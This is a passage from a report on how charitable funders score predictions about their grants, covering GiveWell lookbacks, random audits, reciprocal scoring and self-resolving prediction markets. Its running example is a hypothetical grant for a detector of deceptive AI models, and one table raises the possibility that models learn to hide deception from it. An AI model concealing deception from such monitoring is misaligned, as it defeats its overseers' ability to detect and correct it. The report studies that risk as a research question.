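| Deaths averted, original estimate | 4,300 | 2,200 |
| Deaths averted, new estimate | 7,900 | 450 |
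| Main reason for the change | Each enrolled child cost about $20, not $40 | Fewer children lacked vitamin A, and more would have received supplements anyway |

An investigator can turn a lookback into a resolvable prediction by forecasting the estimate it will produce. Suppose she had predicted, with 80% confidence in each case, that the new estimate would be within a factor of two of the original. The prediction would have been true for New Incentives, where the estimate rose to 1.8 times the original, and false for Helen Keller Intl, where it fell to a fifth.

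The new estimates still depend heavily on the old reasoning. In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), program director Alex Cohen explained that staff could check how many children New Incentives had enrolled and whether they kept to the vaccination schedule. They couldn't check whether fewer children had died, because the only trial of the program was an older one. If that trial overstated the benefit, the estimates of 4,300 and 7,900 are both too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

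GiveWell also had to correct the New Incentives lookback within two weeks. The July 9 version estimated that the $120 million GiveWell had directed to the program had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths. On July 21 staff found an error in their calculation of the cost per death averted, and the estimate rose to about 45,000. GiveWell also decided that the $120 million figure was misleading because it included money not yet spent and infants not yet enrolled, so it narrowed the comparison to the first $17 million. A prediction that the lookback would report at least 35,000 deaths averted would have been false on July 9 and true after the correction. The investigator can guard against this by telling the judge to wait six months after publication and use the latest version.

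#### Better evidence for a lookback

Some of GiveWell's later lookbacks use evidence that it didn't have when it made the grant. GiveWell couldn't settle its forecast for the chlorine dispenser program on time, but it later found that the program had about as many dispensers as planned and only a third of the expected users. The grantee's own monitoring had shown much higher use. GiveWell began to doubt that monitoring when a separate study in overlapping parts of Kenya found far less chlorine in people's water. It then paid an outside group to follow the grantee's monitoring protocol in the same places.

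GiveWell believes most of the gap came from departures from the protocol, such as in how the grantee's staff chose households and read the chlorine tests. Such errors can compound, so four that each inflate a figure by 30% would almost triple it (1.3⁴ = 2.86). A judge who relied on the grantee's monitoring could easily have marked a failed uptake prediction as true.

GiveWell staff could study deaths directly for a 2023 grant to the Against Malaria Foundation. Provinces of the Democratic Republic of Congo received mosquito nets at different times, so staff compared children born just before a distribution with children born just after it. They had expected nets to cut child mortality by about 25%, and the comparison gave a similar figure. GiveWell had possessed the survey data for years but lacked the staff time to analyze it, and it used an AI coding tool to help.

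A grant in Tanzania was harder to assess. It paid Results for Development, a non-profit, to help the government supply amoxicillin, an antibiotic for pneumonia. The drug's availability in health facilities rose from about 50% in 2017 to about 90% in 2022, but the government had wanted to increase it anyway. Staff tracked paracetamol and other medicines the grant didn't cover as a rough guide to what would have happened without the grant. Their availability rose too, but more slowly. GiveWell counts this as some evidence that the grant helped, though the other medicines may have had different suppliers or been given different priority.

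An investigator can write a comparison like that into the prediction from the start. For grant B, which seeks audit rules in one state, she could name five similar states where the policy group doesn't work and predict that the grant's state will act before at least four of them. This would be a weak test of the group's influence, but naming the states in advance would prevent her from choosing the comparison after seeing the result.

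#### Coefficient Giving's comparison with its forecasts

Coefficient Giving made a quicker comparison in 2026, when it found that most grantees in one funding round were meeting or exceeding its original forecasts. In 2025 it funded ten organizations that raise money for cost-effective charities, after a call for proposals drew about 40 applications. Using reported data for 2025, it calculated that the ten had together moved about $14 million to charities. After adjusting for the quality of the charities and for money that donors would have given anyway, it estimated a return of about five dollars for each dollar spent. Most of the ten were also meeting or exceeding its funding standard.

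A funder can make this comparison within a year because donations are easy to count, but it still has to judge how much donors would have given anyway. The summary gives little evidence about forecasting skill. If each forecast had an even chance of being too low or too high, at least six of ten grantees would beat theirs 38% of the time by luck. Outsiders can't look further because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish its assessments of individual grantees, according to its reply to a reader.

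### Random audits

A careful evaluation takes too long for a funder to do one for every prediction. GiveWell chose its first two lookbacks partly because the grants were large or the findings could inform upcoming decisions. This was a sensible use of staff time, but the results can't show how accurate its forecasts are for grants it didn't choose. In a random audit, the funder instead picks some of its predictions at random, settles those by careful evaluation, and leaves the rest unscored.

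The lottery doesn't weaken the forecaster's reason to be honest. Lehmann (2025) explains why in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check. A proper scoring rule stays proper when it is multiplied by a constant, and the chance of an evaluation is such a constant. In Lehmann's example, forecasters predict whether ten scientific studies would replicate, and they have a reason to be honest about all ten as long as at least one might be repeated.

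Suppose a funder has 40 claims and can afford to judge eight. Each claim has a one-in-five chance of an audit, and the funder multiplies the scores of the audited claims by five. As with the weighted scores in a decision market, the multiplication makes up for the lower chance of being scored, so a forecaster who is risk-neutral (cares only about her average reward) does best by stating her true belief. She would also do best by being honest without the multiplication, because every claim has the same chance of an audit, but multiplying by five keeps the average reward for careful work as large as it would be if every claim were judged.

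If evaluating a claim thoroughly costs $20,000, the funder saves $640,000 by auditing eight claims instead of all 40, but the scores become much noisier. A forecaster who gives all 40 claims an 80% chance and is right about 32 of them has a Brier score of 0.16 on the full set. Her average over eight audited claims will typically differ from this by about 0.08 in either direction. There is a 14% chance that the sample includes none of the eight claims she got wrong, which would give her an excellent score of 0.04.

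The multiplied penalties can also lead a cautious forecaster to move her answers towards 50% if her bonus depends on the score. A missed 80% forecast now carries a penalty of 5 × 0.64 = 3.2. A funder that wants only to learn from the scores can avoid this problem by paying no bonus.

The draw must happen after she records her forecasts, and her answers mustn't affect which claims the funder audits. The judge must also settle every claim in the sample. If staff can swap a difficult claim for an easier one, the funder is again measuring accuracy on claims that are easy to settle. An audit can't help with delay, since a claim about 2045 still can't be checked in 2029. For grant A, the funder could audit predictions about what an outside evaluator would conclude if hired in 2029.

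### Reciprocal scoring

The second kind of substitute requires no evaluation of the work. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing capable forecasters into two groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. The organizer can calculate the scores as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question is about the next century or a policy that nobody will adopt.

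They argue that the method encourages honesty because a forecaster who expects the other group to be able and hardworking will predict its median by working out the best answer herself. But forecasters could also match each other on a lazy answer. In their example, three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and they win a prize only if their answers match. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search gives 100 million and serious modeling gives 500 million. If all three say zero, they all win and none gains by changing her answer, and the same is true of the other two figures. But if one always does the serious modeling and the others know it, the others can win only by doing it too.

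This assumes that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer, but with grants they often don't. Suppose the investigator of grant A has learned in confidence that an early trial of the detector failed. She believes the detector has a 10% chance of finding a user, but the other group has read only the proposal and will probably say 30%. She earns more by also saying 30%, so the funder doesn't get her most useful information.

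Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). With ten people, it is 35%. Even a large team could miss a confidential trial, because hardly anyone could find it. The paper's model assumes that forecasters start with no shared opinion about the answer. Colleagues at a funder usually share one, and anyone who must predict the others' forecasts will lean towards it.

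#### The experiment with 1,284 people

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. In early June 2021, they asked online participants to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices, the temperature in New York and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave a best guess (a median) and four other percentiles. The researchers excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284. They had assigned each person at random to one of three incentives:

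- In the Brier condition, the five people closest to the true outcomes would each win $100.
- In the reciprocal condition, the five people closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel would each win $100.
- In the control condition, five people drawn by lot would each win $100, whatever their accuracy.

The panel consisted of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. The researchers expressed everyone's squared errors on a scale where the control group's average is zero and its standard deviation is one, so a more negative number means greater accuracy:

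| Condition | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, all five percentiles | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The reciprocal group's best guesses were about as good as the Brier group's (*p* = 0.40) and better than the control group's (*p* = 0.001). The reciprocal group also beat the control group across all five percentiles, but did somewhat worse than the Brier group (*p* = 0.03). The second measure matters to a funder because it includes how uncertain people said they were.

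The method looks less effective by averages than by medians. On best guesses, the reciprocal group averaged −0.12 and the control group zero. Given the published standard deviations, that difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The medians are probably the better guide, because a few very bad forecasts can shift an average a lot, but the benefit was modest on either measure.

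Lehmann raises a more basic objection: the participants predicted a separate panel of superforecasters, who have a reputation for accuracy, so the experiment didn't test two groups predicting each other. The participants may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth and much better than they were, which would have given them a stronger reason to look for the right answer than predicting a group of equals. The superforecasters also competed for prizes based on the true outcomes, an incentive the organizer couldn't offer them on a question about 2045.

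#### The COVID-19 policy tournament

In the second study, two teams of experienced forecasters did predict each other's estimates. In the summer of 2020, 22 forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and then how many would die under each of 13 policies, including a federal mask mandate, a three-week stay-at-home order and a $20 billion vaccine prize. Each person's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median.

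The researchers told forecasters to imagine that the government adopted each policy immediately and nothing else changed. This wording avoids the selection problem with mask mandates, so the difference between a forecaster's two estimates is her view of the policy's effect.

Reciprocal scoring can handle the two forecasts for grant B in the same way. The investigator gave an audit rule a 35% chance with the grant and 15% without it, while her skeptical colleague said 35% for both. Suppose another group's median forecasts are 33% with the grant and 30% without it. On the forecast without the grant, the investigator's penalty is 0.0225 and her colleague's is 0.0025, so this score can separate them, which the real outcome cannot do.

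The two COVID-19 teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They expected the combination of a mask mandate, free masks and the stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000, and the vaccine prize to save the fewest.

Some later research is consistent with the rankings. For example, the forecasters ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last, and a study of 114 European regions found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But they ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most American ones.

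### Self-resolving prediction markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to give the reference forecaster more information than the people she is used to score. Their market replaces the true outcome with the last forecast, and it works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and states her own probability.
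2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. When it ends, the last forecast becomes the reference.
4. The organizer pays each earlier forecaster according to how far she moved the market's probability towards the reference. She loses money if she moved it away.
5. The last few forecasters, including the one who supplied the reference, receive a flat fee.

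Let *q* be a person's forecast, *q*₀ the forecast just before hers and *r* the last one. Her payment, in whatever unit the organizer chooses, is:

$$r\ln\frac{q}{q_0}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}$$

Suppose the question is whether grant A's detector will have prevented serious harm by 2045. The previous forecast is 0.5, she says 0.7 and the market ends at 0.8. She receives 0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), which is 0.269 − 0.102, or about 0.167. Here is what she would have received for other answers:

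| Her forecast | Payment if the market ends at 0.8 | Payment if it ends at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.167 | −0.172 |
| 0.8 | 0.193 | −0.362 |
| 0.95 | 0.053 | −1.125 |

A forecaster earns the most by matching the last forecast, and exaggerating costs her money even if she moved in the right direction. If everyone just repeats 0.5, nobody earns anything from the formula. Reciprocal scoring doesn't protect against this, because a group whose members all give the same lazy answer wins the full prize.

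The flat fee prevents a different kind of manipulation. The formula rewards confident agreement, so someone who forecasts just before the end could earn more by pushing the last forecaster towards an extreme answer. If several people with their own evidence forecast after her, that evidence outweighs her influence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough of these later forecasters, honesty is every forecaster's best strategy as long as the others are honest.

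The organizer can control the market's average length by choosing the probability that it stops after each forecast. For an average of 20 forecasters paid by the formula and five paid the flat fee, that probability would be 1/25, or 4%. Each forecaster would have only an 18% chance (1 − 0.96⁵) of being among the last five, who receive the flat fee, so they would still have good reason to take the question seriously.

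The proof requires rational, risk-neutral forecasters who start from the same beliefs. Each must also bring evidence that is independent of everyone else's once the true answer is fixed. That last condition would be hard to meet for Grant A. Twenty-five people who all read the same report from the team don't have 25 independent pieces of evidence, and a later forecaster who treats them as if they did will become far too confident. A funder would also struggle to find 25 informed people for a single grant. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a variant in which a few trusted people go last, and a funder could use its later panel for this. They give no experimental results and call for empirical tests.

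### Shared error, friendly judges and catastrophes

When forecasters score one another, an error they all make doesn't lower their scores. The two COVID-19 teams had a combined median forecast of 280,000 American deaths for 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. If both teams had forecast 280,000, everyone would have earned the full bonus despite being nearly 100,000 deaths too low. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. A later panel can also repeat an error, as GiveWell's lookback would if the old vaccination trial was wrong, but its members see evidence that appeared after the forecast.

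Personal and professional ties can distort either method. AI safety is a small field, and the people best able to judge grant A in 2032 may have trained with the team, may have worked for the same funder or may hope to receive that funder's next grant. The funder can recruit judges from neighboring fields, such as computer security, though they will understand the details less well. In reciprocal scoring, two groups from one community may share a high opinion of a project, and friends in opposite groups can coordinate their answers. Karger and colleagues recommend keeping team membership anonymous. After the COVID-19 tournament, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. On average they put the difference at 15%.

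A third problem affects only methods that pay later. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to reward accuracy afterwards. She will be paid only if the firm survives, so she does best by saying that the risk is zero. A forecaster who will be paid in 2046 for predicting a global catastrophe by 2045 is in the same position, and a panel can't help, because it too would have to survive. Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets avoid the problem by paying straight away.

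### Is the evidence good enough to use these methods?

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding honest answers without checking them against the truth, including reciprocal scoring, and concluded that he couldn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. The experimental evidence is sparse and weak, mostly because the mechanisms are complicated. People who don't understand how their answers affect their reward have no particular reason to be honest.

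In one experiment in the review, payments meant to encourage truthful reports had the opposite effect. Online workers received a simple private signal and earned more if their reports matched in certain ways. Over repeated rounds, they learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and they were less truthful than a comparison group on fixed pay. Lehmann cautions that the game was unusually easy to manipulate and that telling the truth took no effort. Fixed pay would probably do worse on a difficult forecast, since it gives people no reason to do the research.

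Other studies seem more encouraging, often for a reason that has little to do with the mechanism. In most tests of the Bayesian truth serum, a method that compares people's answers with their predictions of other people's answers, researchers told participants only that honesty would earn them the most. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, and 47% after hearing that honesty paid. People who really had to donate gave 44%. The statement brought people's answers close to real donations, but it would have had the same effect without a scoring formula behind it. Lehmann also warns that the statement may be untrue, because honesty pays best only if everyone else is honest too.

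The strongest support comes from studies of methods close to reciprocal scoring. Lehmann cites a 2025 study of forecasts about low-probability events. In that study, forecasters scored against a combination of other people's forecasts were more accurate than those without an incentive, and about as accurate as those with Brier scores. This study and the experiment on 1,284 people make a reasonable case for a trial. Both compared forecasts with outcomes the researchers could eventually observe, so neither shows how the method performs over twenty years.

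In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest introducing the method gradually on questions about threats to humanity's survival. Whenever organizers ask a question that they can't settle for years, they also ask each forecaster to predict another group's median forecast, which they can score almost at once. Karger and his colleagues call this shadowing, and would trust the quick scores only where they help reduce random variation or bias in the forecasts, or predict outcomes that someone can check.

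A funder could apply the same test to its own staff. It could add a reciprocal question to each of 50 predictions that resolve within two years, then check whether the investigators with the best reciprocal scores also have the best Brier scores. If they don't, the funder has no reason to trust their reciprocal scores when the question is how likely grant A is to prevent harm by 2045.

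## Why do funders end up predicting what is easy to check?

Funders end up predicting what is easy to check because the investigator who makes the predictions also picks the claims, and predictions about clear claims take her much less time to write. In the prompt for its optional table, which Prieto quotes, Open Philanthropy advises investigators to scan the grant write-up "for expectations or worries you could make predictions about". An investigator with ten minutes to spare can write five predictions about hires and papers, or spend all ten working out what it would mean for an AI developer to "use" a deception detector.

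Her score gives her no reason to attempt the harder claim. Suppose she is perfectly calibrated and makes five claims, each with a 90% chance of coming true. Her expected Brier score is 0.09. If she adds the uptake prediction for grant A, which has a 24% chance, her expected average worsens to about 0.105, even though her colleagues would learn the most from that prediction.

Forecasting sites partly avoid this problem. Metaculus awards more points on more popular questions, and traders in a prediction market can stake more money on the questions they care about. Prieto points out that both methods need a crowd of forecasters, while a question in a grant write-up has only one forecaster. A funder could instead have a colleague give each claim a weight when the investigator records it. The investigator shouldn't set the weights herself, because she could put most of the weight on the claims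 she was surest of.

Open Philanthropy's staff don't seem to have chosen safe predictions to improve their scores, though. About half of their scored predictions came true, and very few had a probability above 90%. Some claims are easy to check but still hard to predict, such as whether an organization will hire two researchers by December.

### What the published predictions are about

Prieto gives seven examples of the funder's predictions. Sorted by their place in the causal chain, they look like this:

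| Step | Prediction | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The grantee will have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK | 70% |
| Activity | The grantee will hire analysts, senior associates and a communications person | 60% |
| Output | The project will identify about 100 advocates and groups | 70% |
| Uptake | The grantee will play a lead role in winning more than 20 cage-free commitments | Not given |
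| Uptake | Researchers will run a trial that deliberately exposes volunteers to COVID-19 to test a vaccine | 20% |
| Opinion of the work | A trusted expert will think it "very good" | 75% |
| Funder's decision | The funder will want to renew the grant | 80% |

None of the seven predictions is about a benefit that anyone has received. The cage-free prediction comes closest, since it adds that the commitments would improve the lives of more than 20 million hens "if implemented". But a judge can mark it true once enough companies have made the promise, even if no hen has left a cage. Seven examples are too few to show how common each kind is among 2,850 predictions.

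GiveWell publishes its forecasts on its grant pages, so a rough count is possible there. This report's own count covers 72 forecasts that GiveWell attached to 17 grants between March 2016 and March 2019. The 17 are not a random sample, GiveWell's practice may have changed since, and a few forecasts could go in more than one row:

| What the forecast is about | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's own later decisions | 30 | It will recommend another grant to Charity Science Health by August 2018 (80%) |
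| GiveWell's own later estimates | 17 | It will estimate that New Incentives is over three times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, which gives people cash (50%) |
| The grantee's staff, money and operations | 12 | Evidence Action will hire a chief program officer and at least one other leader by the end of 2019 (75%) |
| Uptake by others | 3 | One for the World will move over $2.5 million to GiveWell's top charities in 2020 (25%) |
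| Study results and health outcomes | 10 | New Incentives will raise vaccination rates by 6 to 17 percentage points, and a trial will detect it (55%) |

Almost two thirds of the forecasts are about what GiveWell would decide or estimate. These are easy to check because GiveWell's own files contain the answers. They aren't trivial, since a decision to name a new top charity draws on a lot of evidence about the charity's effects. But such a forecast can also come true because the funder lowered its standards, or because the person who predicted a renewal then argued for it.

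Nine of the ten forecasts in the last row come from two grants, both of which involved a planned study. The New Incentives forecast was easy to check because researchers were already going to measure vaccination rates. A funder can therefore make some important claims checkable by paying for the measurement when it makes the grant.

### Short horizons and flat accuracy

Claims that are easy to check also tend to resolve soon. Of Open Philanthropy's predictions, 49% were due to resolve in two years or less, about three quarters in less than three years, and only 13% in four years or more. The true horizons are slightly longer because Prieto counts from the day the investigator submitted the grant for approval, which was after the investigator wrote the predictions.

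Surprisingly, the long-range predictions were about as accurate as the short-range ones. Prieto tentatively suggests that investigators avoid long-range questions that look hopeless. For example, suppose an investigator can predict half of the two-year claims she thinks of fairly well, with an expected Brier score of 0.15, and the other half no better than chance, at 0.25. Only one in five of her six-year claims is as predictable as the better half. If she wrote down every claim, she would average 0.20 on the two-year claims and 0.23 on the six-year ones. If she writes down only those she feels able to predict, she averages 0.15 on both, and the six-year claims seem no harder to predict.

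Prieto compares three other sets of forecasts:

- In the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament whose organizers set the questions, accuracy fell as the horizon grew.
- On Metaculus, where members of the site write most of the questions, it fell less clearly.
- On PredictionBook, a website where people record predictions of their own choosing, long-range forecasts scored better than short-range ones.

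We would expect this pattern if forecasters pick easy long-range questions when they are free to choose. But the three projects differ in many other ways, and Prieto offers this explanation only as a working hypothesis.

He also suggests a more innocent form of selection. A research grant may lead to a prediction about what the research will find, and nobody can score it until the work is done. If the team takes four years instead of two, scoring is delayed, but the finding is no harder to predict. Some of the funder's long-range predictions may be of this kind.

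There is also little evidence about long-range predictions. Open Philanthropy's practice was about six years old when Prieto counted, so any four-year prediction that had come due must have been made in roughly the first two years. This record isn't good evidence that a funder could predict the effects of its grants six years ahead as well as it predicts next year's hires.

### The trade-off between rigor and relevance

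Karger and colleagues, writing about threats to humanity's survival, describe a trade-off between rigor (whether objective evidence can settle a question) and relevance (whether the question bears on the decision). The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to settle, while those that settle quickly may be of little use to a decision-maker. This difficulty, they note, led to the complaint that early forecasting tournaments were games of "trivial pursuits".

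Prieto gives the trade-off as one reason some of his colleagues saw little value in writing predictions. GiveWell considered its forecasting score reasonable, but its biggest lesson was that it still had to work out how to make forecasting useful to its researchers.

A funder that cares only about relevance can also go wrong, by making a forecast that is hard to judge. Open Philanthropy (2017) describes a $2.5 million grant to Harvard for research on solar geoengineering, which means cooling the earth by reflecting sunlight away. The one public forecast for the grant was an 80% chance that the funder would consider it a success in ten years. Success is what the funder most wants to know about, but the forecast doesn't define it. The write-up also lists several specific worries, such as that the program might have had enough money anyway, or that progress in geoengineering might weaken efforts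 to cut emissions. A judge in 2027 will have to decide how much each worry counts, and a verdict of "true" won't show which of them didn't come true.

Karger and colleagues recommend mixing rigorous questions with relevant ones. To make the rigorous ones more relevant, they would use a cluster of early signs, each closely linked to the distant outcome but only weakly linked to the others, because seeing several signs that always appear together is little more informative than seeing one. In 2015, for instance, experts named three early signs of a future in which AI displaces many white-collar workers by about 2040. For grant A, a published paper, a conference talk and a few citations would nearly always come together. The funder would learn more from a successful outside test and a developer's request for the code. Karger and colleagues admit that no one yet knows how quickly the link between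 early signs and distant outcomes fades, and that choosing the signs still depends on judgment.

Forecasts about AI show how progress on a well-defined measure can differ from progress on the thing people care about. Prieto's 2023 analysis of the AI questions commissioned in 2019, published by Coefficient Giving, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. He thinks this is consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lagged behind, though he warns that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. A funder that followed only the benchmarks, because they were the clearest measure, would have overestimated how much was changing outside the laboratory.

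### What simple claims are good for

The best-known use of simple claims is practice. If an investigator's 80% predictions come true only 65% of the time, she needs about 50 of them before the gap clearly exceeds what chance would produce. She could collect 50 results about hires and papers within a few years, but she would need 50 grants to collect as many about uptake if she made one uptake prediction per grant. The subject hardly matters if the only goal is practice. GiveWell, for example, has run a staff tournament on elections, Olympic medals and whether celebrity couples would stay together.

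Easy-to-check predictions also reveal failing projects early, as the ones about hires and a paper would for grant A. They take so little effort that dropping them would save almost nothing.

Skill at predicting hires may not carry over to predicting uptake. Neither funder's review gives accuracy separately for each step of the causal chain. When a reader suggested sorting Open Philanthropy's predictions by type, Prieto replied that this would be impossible at scale because of how staff had worded them. A language model could now sort them first, and a person could check a sample. Until a funder tries this, good calibration on early milestones is weak evidence of good calibration on later steps.

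### The coverage count

Open Philanthropy recorded forecasts to capture the reasoning behind its grants. A funder can check whether its own forecasts do this by listing the claims that the case for a grant depends on and counting how many have a prediction.

In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Open Philanthropy hoped to attract new researchers, make the subject an accepted part of machine learning, and let people already in the field spend more time on it and do better work. The forecast about spending and reputation has some bearing on the subject's acceptance but doesn't cover the other two hopes.

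The case for the grant also rested on a belief that no other funder was likely to provide substantial money soon. Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, and expected a decision some months later. A one-line prediction about that application would have been easy to settle, and the result would have shown how much the center depended on this funder. Some relevant claims are just as easy to check as the irrelevant ones, but investigators miss them because they don't look for them in the case for the grant.

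For grant A, suppose the investigator's first draft has four predictions: the team will hire two researchers, publish a paper, give a talk at a major conference, and do well enough that the funder wants to renew. The case for the grant rests on eight claims:

| Claim | In the first draft? | How the funder could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| The team can recruit the researchers it needs | Yes | Keep the prediction about hires |
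| A model's internal activity looks different when it misleads its user | No | Predict whether the detector beats a simple check of the model's answers |
| A detector built on some models works on others | No | Predict the outside test |
| Models won't learn to hide deception from the detector | No | Pay specialists to try to defeat it, and predict whether they fail |
| AI developers will run it on their own models | No | Predict uptake |
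| A developer that gets a warning will act on it | No | Name a date for a panel to judge |
| Nobody else would build an equally good detector as soon | No | Record an estimate that will never be scored |
| Undetected deception could cause serious harm | No | Ask one question for all grants in this area |

The first draft covers one of the eight claims. The paper doesn't count towards the other seven, because it could report that the detector had failed. The revised set has resolvable predictions for five claims, and the funder has at least written something down about the other three. Many investigators already write at least five predictions.

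The list should include the investigator's worries as well as her hopes. Prieto told a reader that only 2% of the funder's predictions were about something bad happening, even though the prompt also asks for worries.

Like the Brier score, a bare count treats every claim as equally important, so the investigator should mark the claims that would have changed her decision if she had known they were false. In grant A, hiring problems might only delay the work, but if models learn to hide from the detector, the grant has little left to offer. She can also raise her coverage by leaving awkward claims off the list, so a colleague should compile the list from the write-up. If the colleague can't find the claims there, the case for the grant probably needs rewriting.

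### Changing who chooses, and what

A simpler rule is to require one prediction for each step of the causal chain. This prevents investigators from predicting only hires and papers, and it takes less work than listing every claim. But an investigator in a hurry can fill the bottom row with something like a 1% chance that deceptive AI causes a catastrophe within two years. That prediction satisfies the rule and almost guarantees her an excellent score, but the funder learns nothing about the grant from it. Letting her leave a row blank and explain why would be better.

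The funder could also have a colleague read the write-up and pick the claims, while the investigator supplies the probabilities. If Prieto's explanation of the flat accuracy is right, the investigator's long-range scores will get worse, because she can no longer avoid the questions she finds hard. The funder would learn more from those scores than from the better ones she gets by picking her own claims.

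In 2022 Prieto wrote that Open Philanthropy was trying suggestions from other people, and that it was too early to say whether they helped. He doubted that outsiders could do this well, because they would have to learn most of the background from the investigator, and grantees might resent an outsider who pressed them for results. A colleague at the funder at least knows some of the background and can read the confidential file.

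GiveWell has been able to involve outsiders because it publishes much of its reasoning. It put some of its forecasts on Metaculus and offered $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments. According to *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series*, three GiveWell researchers judged each comment without seeing its author's name, and some of the comments with the greatest impact brought in new evidence. But GiveWell had chosen the questions, so the exercise tested its probabilities and not its choice of which claims to forecast. Outsiders who choose the questions may also favor ones that are easy to check, as FutureSearch did when it left out proposals that didn't fit its outcome.

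Some important claims will have no source that can settle them. In November 2017, for example, GiveWell gave a 5% chance that New Incentives would raise vaccination rates by less than 6 percentage points and that GiveWell would falsely believe the effect was larger. GiveWell couldn't mark this true without first discovering its own mistake. The forecast was still worth recording, because a 5% risk that the program is much weaker than GiveWell believes is relevant to the funding decision. For a claim like this, the investigator should add a review date and a short list of what the reviewer should consider. The Harvard forecast has the date but not the list. If there are many such claims, the funder can judge a random sample of them.

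### Strategy-level questions

Prieto also wondered whether investigators should spend less time on individual grants and more on broad questions of strategy. Such a question tests an assumption that many grants share. If fifteen grants depend on AI developers letting outside tools examine their models, one question about that assumption can serve all fifteen. Ten hours spent wording and researching it would come to 40 minutes per grant.

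In 2025, the American government was cutting foreign aid, and GiveWell needed to know how much money global health programs would lose. In March, it collected forecasts from 11 outside experts, 25 superforecasters, its own research staff and Metaculus users (GiveWell, 2025). GiveWell's *Response to Foreign Aid Cuts* reports that its researchers forecast a potential 50% cut in American funding for global health and a 35% fall in global health funding overall. This information affects the value of almost every health grant GiveWell makes, and no prediction about a single grantee could have provided it.

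Open Philanthropy granted $1,071,000 over two years for similar work on AI, in which a panel of AI experts forecasts potentially harmful AI capabilities (*Forecasting Research Initiative AI Progress Forecasting Panel*). The results could inform the last claim in the table for grant A, that undetected deception could cause serious harm.

These questions can't replace predictions about grants, because they don't show which of the fifteen grantees did good work. Fifteen grants that share one assumption also provide only one result to score. People who write these questions are still tempted to ask about whatever is easiest to count. Good Judgment Inc's *Superforecasting Global Health Spending* (2025), prepared for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, asks how American spending in 2026 will compare with 2024, in total and for programs such as HIV and malaria. For total foreign assistance, it names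 the government website ForeignAssistance.gov as the source. Dollars are much easier to count than children who miss their malaria treatment. Because the questions are about spending, GiveWell still has to estimate how a cut of a given size affects people's health.

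## What happens when grantees are judged by the predictions?

Grantees who know that a prediction will affect their next grant have a reason to make it come true, whether or not that helps the project. They can shift effort to whatever the funder measures. If they help draft the predictions, they can also choose wording that is easy to satisfy or overstate their chances of success.

### Effort moves to the measured task

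Suppose the grant A team, which is building a deception detector, works 100 hours a week. It spends *a* hours on milestone work, such as the paper the funder expects, and *b* hours on exploratory work, such as looking for ways a model could fool the detector. The project needs both, so let its impact be √(*ab*), which is zero if the team skips either kind of work. Let the percentage chance of hitting the milestone equal *a*. An even split gives a 50% chance and an impact of 50. Spending 90 hours on milestone work and 10 on exploratory work raises the chance to 90% but cuts the impact to 30.

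How far the team moves depends on how much the milestone matters to it. Let *k* be the amount of impact the team would give up for one more percentage point of success on the milestone. The team then maximizes √(*ab*) + *ka*, and the resulting impact is 50/√(1 + *k*²):

| *k* | Hours on milestone work | Chance of hitting the milestone | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 60% | 49 |
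| 0.5 | 72 | 72% | 45 |
| 1.33 | 90 | 90% | 30 |

A weak incentive does little damage because moving a few hours away from an even split barely changes the impact, but a strong one cuts the impact by 40% while the funder's records show a great improvement.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why so many contracts pay a fixed sum even when part of the work is easy to measure. In one example, a homeowner hires a contractor. She can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. He is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't care how he divides them, so for a fixed payment he will divide them as she asks. If she adds even a small bonus for speed, he will put all his effort into speed. The fixed payment is therefore best when the job is worthless without some attention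 to detail, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

The result is so extreme because the contractor has no preference between the tasks. Most researchers care about their project's impact, which is why a small incentive does so little harm in the table above.

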